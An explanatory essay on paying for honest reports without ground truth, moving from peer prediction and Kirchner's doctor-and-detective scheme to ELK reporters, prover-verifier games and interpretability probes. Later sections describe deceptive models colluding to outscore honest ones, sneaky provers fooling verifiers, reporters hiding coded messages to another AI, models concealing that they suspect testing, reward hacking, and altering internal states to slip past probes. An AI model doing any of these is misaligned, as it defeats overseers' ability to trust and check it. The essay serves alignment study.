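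The textbook objection has a formal counterpart in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014), which studies schemes that pay two people according to how closely their answers agree. Waggoner and Chen showed that such schemes can elicit common knowledge, meaning what both people know, know that the other knows, and so on. For example, someone who recognises a woodcock in a picture may type "bird" because the other player may not know the species. They also proved that no scheme can guarantee more specific answers unless it assumes something about what each person knows.

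Here is one of their examples, retold with doctors. Suppose 40% of patients are healthy, 35% have an early disease and 25% have an advanced one. The first doctor has a test that detects the disease but not its stage. The second can recognise only the advanced stage, and calls everyone else healthy because that is slightly more likely than early disease. Both get paid if they agree.

When the first doctor's test is positive, the disease is early 58% of the time, and in those cases the second doctor will say "healthy". So the first doctor says "healthy" too. The second doctor can work this out, and therefore says "healthy" even when the disease is advanced. Both doctors end up calling every patient healthy, although 60% are ill and 25% of all patients have advanced disease, which both doctors can detect.

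### Subtracting the agreement that comes cheaply

Peer prediction schemes pay people according to how well their reports predict other people's reports, without checking any of them against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a version that pays nothing for always giving the same answer. In its simplest form, two doctors both see patient 1, while only the first sees patient 2 and only the second sees patient 3. Each doctor earns 1 if their reports on patient 1 match, and loses 1 if the first doctor's report on patient 2 matches the second's report on patient 3. The scheme subtracts this second kind of match because it can't come from having examined the same person.

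The table shows the average pay when 10% of patients are ill and the doctors make no mistakes. Two honest reports on different patients match with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82.

| What both doctors do | Match on same patient | Match on different patients | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Swap every report | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Always say T | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss separate coins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
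| Say T for even-numbered birthdays | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium pays more than honest effort if the doctors can't tell the patients apart before examining them. They acknowledge in a footnote that swapping pays the same as honesty. Zheng, Yu and Chen note in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) that later schemes for multiple-choice questions have the same gap. The birthday rule breaks the proof's condition because it lets the doctors tell patients apart without examining them. It pays nearly three times as much as honesty because birthdays divide the patients more evenly than the disease does.

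Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) showed in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this weakness is general. For any scheme that relies only on reports and requires no knowledge of how the observations are distributed, there are situations in which every participant does better by reporting something irrelevant that takes little effort to observe. They propose instead paying for accuracy on a random sample of reports, which a trusted evaluator checks, and paying a flat fee for the rest. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as wasteful.

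Suppose the amounts in the table are in thousands of euros and an examination costs the doctor €9 in effort. If the patient checks a report against a trusted doctor's and pays by the same formula, an honest doctor earns €180 on average for that report, while a doctor who bases reports on birthdays earns nothing. If unchecked reports earn a flat fee, the honest doctor's extra earnings cover the effort of examining once the patient checks 5% of reports.

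If peer prediction replaces the flat fee and every other doctor bases reports on birthdays, a doctor who joins them earns €500 per unchecked report, while an honest doctor earns nothing on average from unchecked reports. A doctor who switches to honesty alone then gains only if the patient checks about 75% of reports. If all the doctors could switch together, they would gain only if the patient checked at least 66%. Peer prediction is worse than the flat fee here because it also rewards doctors for agreeing with the group.

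*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the theorem behind this comparison largely assumes its conclusion, since it covers schemes that already pay more for reporting an easily observed signal than for honesty, even when honesty takes no effort. The paper still considers the critique potentially very strong, because such signals are common in practice. That seems right for doctors, who can see a patient's age and sex as soon as the patient walks in.

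Kirchner's patient has nobody to do the checks. In ELK, people can check only the easy cases, which are not a random sample, and the human simulator gets them all right.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to score and train language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of model A's answer before and after reading model B's. Model B's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If B's answer makes A's four times as likely, B scores log 4, or about 1.4. If it makes A's answer less likely, B loses points. The method doesn't require the expert to identify the correct answer.

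In the training experiment, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs and no answer key. Four copies of Llama, one with instructions to deceive, supplied these answers, and the expert was SmolLM-135M, which has only 135 million parameters. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

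Peer prediction seemed to work best when the expert was much smaller than the models it scored. It still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size, while direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the grader's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so depends more on what it reads. A misleading answer then does more harm and lowers its author's score more.

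Their detailed results are less consistent. A 360-million-parameter expert gave the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model the higher score on 80% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44% of questions for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is worse than chance. Yet a 7-billion-parameter expert managed 81% with a much smaller model. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to −0.56 in general knowledge. Someone using the method would need questions with known answers to find out which expert works, as the researchers recommend.

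The theorems show that a model can't gain by deceiving when the others are honest, but they don't cover models that deceive together. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, by contrast, switching from honesty to deception generally lowered a participant's score, even when most of the others were deceptive.

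These participants deceived because of their instructions, and they had not learned to coordinate. Models can also agree on a falsehood without coordinating if they learned the same mistake from similar data.

Some entrants to the ELK contest proposed training several reporters on different data, or from different random starting points, and keeping those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center replied that this can help only if some of the reporters are already honest direct translators, and that getting even one would solve most of the problem. If training favours particular human simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to favour those simulators even more. They can agree by relying on the camera footage, just as the doctors can agree by relying on birthdays. Reporters that simulate the same person watching the same footage will all report that the diamond is there,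 even after someone has stolen it.

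## Paying a doctor whom a detective cannot predict

Kirchner's third scheme replaces the second doctor with a detective who never examines the patient. The detective reads the doctor's past reports and guesses the next one. The detective gets the fee if the guess is right, and the doctor gets it otherwise. *The Greedy Doctor Problem* argues that a doctor who calls everyone ill, or alternates between H and T, leaves a pattern that a detective can find.

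This is matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the fee is 1. A doctor who reports H or T with equal probability, whatever came before, beats the detective half the time and earns ½ per visit on average. No doctor can guarantee a higher average, because a detective who guesses by tossing a coin is also right half the time.

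When half the patients are ill, a doctor's reports are unpredictable in this sense whether the doctor reports honestly, swaps every report, or examines nobody and tosses a private coin. Each strategy earns ½, and tossing a coin also saves the effort of examining anyone. The scheme therefore rewards unpredictability but gives the doctor no reason to prefer the truth.

The detective also has no reason to study an honest doctor's reports, because doing so works no better than guessing at random. If studying takes any effort, the detective does best to stop, and a doctor who expects this can go back to calling everyone ill and still earn ½.

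### The simulation

Kirchner tested the scheme with Q-learning doctors and a detective program that continually looked for patterns, predicting each report from the previous ten. The doctors learned to base their reports on the observation, but half of the doctors reported the opposite of what they observed.

This is what the game predicts. The program could base its report only on the current observation, so it had four fixed policies: always report H, always report T, report what it observed, or report the opposite. The detective soon learns to predict a doctor that uses either of the first two, which leaves the honest and swapped policies, and these pay the same.

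Kirchner explains the result by saying that a Q-learning program has no random number generator, so its randomness has to come from the observation. The program does sometimes pick a report at random in order to explore. But if it does so on 5% of visits, as in Kirchner's first simulation, a doctor that otherwise always says T will say T 97.5% of the time and earn only 0.025 per visit. The program cannot change how often it explores, so the observation is its only adequate source of randomness.

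A doctor with a long memory could beat this detective without any randomness by following a de Bruijn sequence, a repeating list of 2,048 reports in which every possible run of eleven occurs exactly once per cycle. Each run of ten reports appears twice per cycle, followed once by H and once by T, so remembering the last ten reports doesn't help the detective predict the next. A detective who remembered more would start to predict the reports when the list repeated.

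### Other sources of randomness

Kirchner expects a more sophisticated doctor to end up relying on the observation too, because true randomness is hard to get and computers usually generate numbers that only look random. A LessWrong commenter disagreed, pointing out that anyone can make random numbers from the unpredictable noise a digital camera records with its lens cap on. The commenter added that cryptographic generators, which stretch a short secret number called a seed into a long stream of digits, pass every statistical test that a computer can run in a reasonable time.

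The post partly answers this by supposing that the detective is an exact clone of the doctor. The clone has the same generators and will choose a seed in the same way. This works if the doctor takes the seed from something they both know, such as the date, but it fails if the doctor uses camera noise, because two identical cameras record different noise.

The doctor can even get a secret seed from the patient. A doctor who calls everyone ill for 256 visits earns nothing from them, giving up about 128 fees, but gets 256 coin flips that the clone has never seen. The doctor can feed these flips into a cryptographic generator to produce unpredictable reports for the rest of their career. If the effort of an examination is worth a tenth of a fee, the doctor recovers the loss after skipping 1,280 examinations.

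The clone argument is more plausible for a program than for a person, because the people who run an AI could deny it a camera. But they would still have to let it see the observation, and a real observation contains much more than one coin flip. A blood test, for example, produces a page of numbers. A doctor who says H when one number's last digit is even and T when it is odd will earn ½, even against a clone. This doctor has to run the test but doesn't have to interpret it, even though the patient is paying for the interpretation.

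If the patient also showed the detective the test results, a detective who was a clone of the doctor could predict the report from the last digit, but could also work out the correct diagnosis and predict every honest report, so the honest doctor would earn nothing. The scheme therefore works only if the detective does not know what the patient wants to find out. This is hard to reconcile with Kirchner's claim that the doctor and the patient have the same facts and differ only in how well they reason. If that were true, a detective as clever as the doctor could predict an honest doctor perfectly.

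### When illness is rare

Kirchner's footnote that biased coins "work analogously" is wrong for this scheme. Suppose 10% of patients are ill. The detective guesses H every time against an honest doctor and is wrong on 10% of visits, so the doctor earns 0.10 per visit. A doctor who ignores the patients and reports the result of a private fair coin toss earns 0.50 per visit.

Taking away the coin doesn't restore honesty, provided that the doctor has a memory. The doctor can examine two patients, store the results and use them for the next two reports:

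1. The first report is H if the two results were the same and T if they were different. They differ 18% of the time, so the detective guesses H, and the doctor earns 0.18 on average.
2. The second report says which case it was. If the results were the same, H means that both patients were healthy and T that both were ill. The detective guesses H and is wrong only if both were ill, which adds 0.01. If the results were different, the report says which of the two patients was ill. Either is equally likely, so this adds half of 0.18, or 0.09.

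The total is 0.28 over two visits, or 0.14 per visit, compared with 0.10 for honesty. Someone who knew the code could recover both stored results exactly, but the reports contain no information about the doctor's current patients. Storing longer runs pays more, up to about 0.23 per visit.

A patient who knows how common the illness is can partly fix this by changing the payments. If 10% of patients are ill, the doctor could earn 9 for an unpredicted T and 1 for an unpredicted H, while the detective loses whatever the doctor gains. The table gives the doctor's average pay per visit when the detective knows the doctor's policy and guesses as well as possible.

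| What the doctor does | Equal stakes | Stakes of 9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Swap every report | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Toss a private fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Use pairs of stored results | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Say T at random on 10% of visits | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The new stakes even separate honest reports from swapped ones, which no payment rule can do when the illness affects exactly half the patients. They don't help against the doctor in the last row, who says T as often as an honest doctor would but picks the patients at random.

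### Bets that the truth never settles

Kirchner ends by comparing the doctor and the detective to logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. In the theory, traders bet on such statements in a market whose prices are set so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. In Kirchner's comparison, the detective is like a trader, and a doctor whom no detective can predict is like a market that no trader can exploit.

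The market's prices are informative because proofs eventually settle the bets. Suppose the price stays at 0.50 for a type of statement that turns out to be true 90% of the time. A trader who keeps buying makes an average of 0.40 on each bet, so in a market that nobody can exploit, the price has to rise. In the detective's game, however, the doctor's own next report settles the bet, so a detective who discovered that the doctor swaps every report couldn't make any money from knowing this.

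The comparison also reverses the roles, since the market in Garrabrant's theory makes the predictions, while Kirchner's doctor tries to be unpredictable. Kirchner thought that "some more wiggling" might turn the scheme into a full logical inductor, but acknowledged that many parts were missing. One of them is a supply of cases in which the truth comes out, which the patient lacked from the start.

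### Provers and verifiers

The scheme reminded another commenter of a proof system, in which a prover offers proofs and a verifier looks for flaws in them. Unlike the detective, who sees only a string of H's and T's, the verifier can read the steps of a proof and may be able to check them even without being able to come up with them.

Kirchner later worked on a system of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. In each round, the researchers used solutions from earlier provers to train a new verifier to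 tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and then trained the prover against it.

Kirchner and colleagues compared the helpful prover with a model trained only to get the right answer. That model became very good at the problems, but its solutions became so strange that people struggled to judge them in 45 seconds each. The helpful prover ended up solving substantially more problems than it did before training, and its solutions were as easy to judge as they had been then. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only on answers, a difference that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

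The verifier learned from problems with known answers, which were used to label its training examples and to determine whether each prover had done its job. The paper describes this as the easier case and leaves training without labels to future work. So this method does not solve the greedy doctor problem, but it could help a patient who has many old cases with known outcomes and wants to train a nurse to check a doctor's reasoning.

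The experiments also give some idea of what happens when only the verifier's approval counts. To test their verifiers, the researchers trained separate provers purely to get high scores from them, and counted an attack as successful if fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. Over five rounds, numbered from 0, attacks on a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power kept working until round 4. Attacks on a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power failed after round 0, at least within the training time allowed.

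A bigger verifier was not always better. One as large as the prover failed to become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using an exact clone as the detective, as Kirchner had wanted.

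### Rewarding an AI for surprising answers

Some entrants to the ELK contest also proposed rewarding answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the prediction model's internal state changes. Such a rule should favour the direct translator. When the camera shows the diamond, the human simulator always reports that it is there, but the direct translator's answer depends on whether someone has stolen it.

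The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that a reporter can use the internal state as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the footage would be 95% sure that the diamond was there. The reporter could use an irrelevant internal number to answer "gone" in one in twenty such cases, and make up the rest of the story to match. Its answers would vary with the internal state, but that variation would give no information about the diamond. This reporter works like the doctor who reads the last digit of the blood test. When the footage leaves no room for doubt, it answers correctly, so the labelled examples don't expose it.

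Random answers are of little use to anyone, so entrants proposed a better rule based on usefulness. They would train a second AI to do some task using the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter if those answers helped. The most common task was to guess the prediction model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. A second AI with limited computing power would struggle to recover those numbers from answers that used them only as a seed. The direct translator's answers seem much easier to use.

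The weakness is that a reporter can help the second AI with messages that people don't notice. If it can phrase each yes-or-no answer in eight ways, the choice of phrase carries three bits, while the answer carries at most one. It can also agree on a code with the second AI and arbitrarily answer questions when people have no idea what the truth is. Similarly, a doctor who earns a bonus for helping a colleague predict blood counts could hide the counts in the wording of a false diagnosis.

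Entrants tried to prevent this by stripping out the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC then imagined a reporter that describes a consistent world but carries the code in details nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions would not be enough, because the footage also leaves open whether someone has tampered with the camera, and the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code. ARC acknowledged that such a code might take too much computation to be practical, and awarded prizes to proposals that only this harder counterexample could defeat.

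### Reading the expert's internal state

Although a patient can't look inside a doctor's head, an AI's developers can record every number it computes. Working out what those numbers mean is difficult, and it has become more urgent as models do more reasoning without writing it down, which also limits what a verifier can learn from their written solutions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

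*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that closely resembles the proposal to reward usefulness to another AI. The method starts with two copies of a language model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, as ARC feared.

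The descriptions nevertheless read plausibly and became more informative during training. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with independent methods. This doesn't refute ARC, which rejects any strategy that could fail in a conceivable case, but it suggests that people can still learn something new from a strategy ARC would reject.

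Other tools have more specific targets. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn a reward, and describes probes (small programs that read activations) that detect it in real time. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a way to read concepts from a model's middle layers. It found the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than earlier methods did, though they present the work as preliminary.

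Probes usually learn from labelled examples, so the ELK problem arises again. If people can label only the easy cases, a probe for "the diamond is there" may learn to detect "a person would think the diamond is there". If a probe decides a model's reward, the model could also get more reward by changing its internal state so that the probe misses the lie.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. According to Lindsey, it now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.
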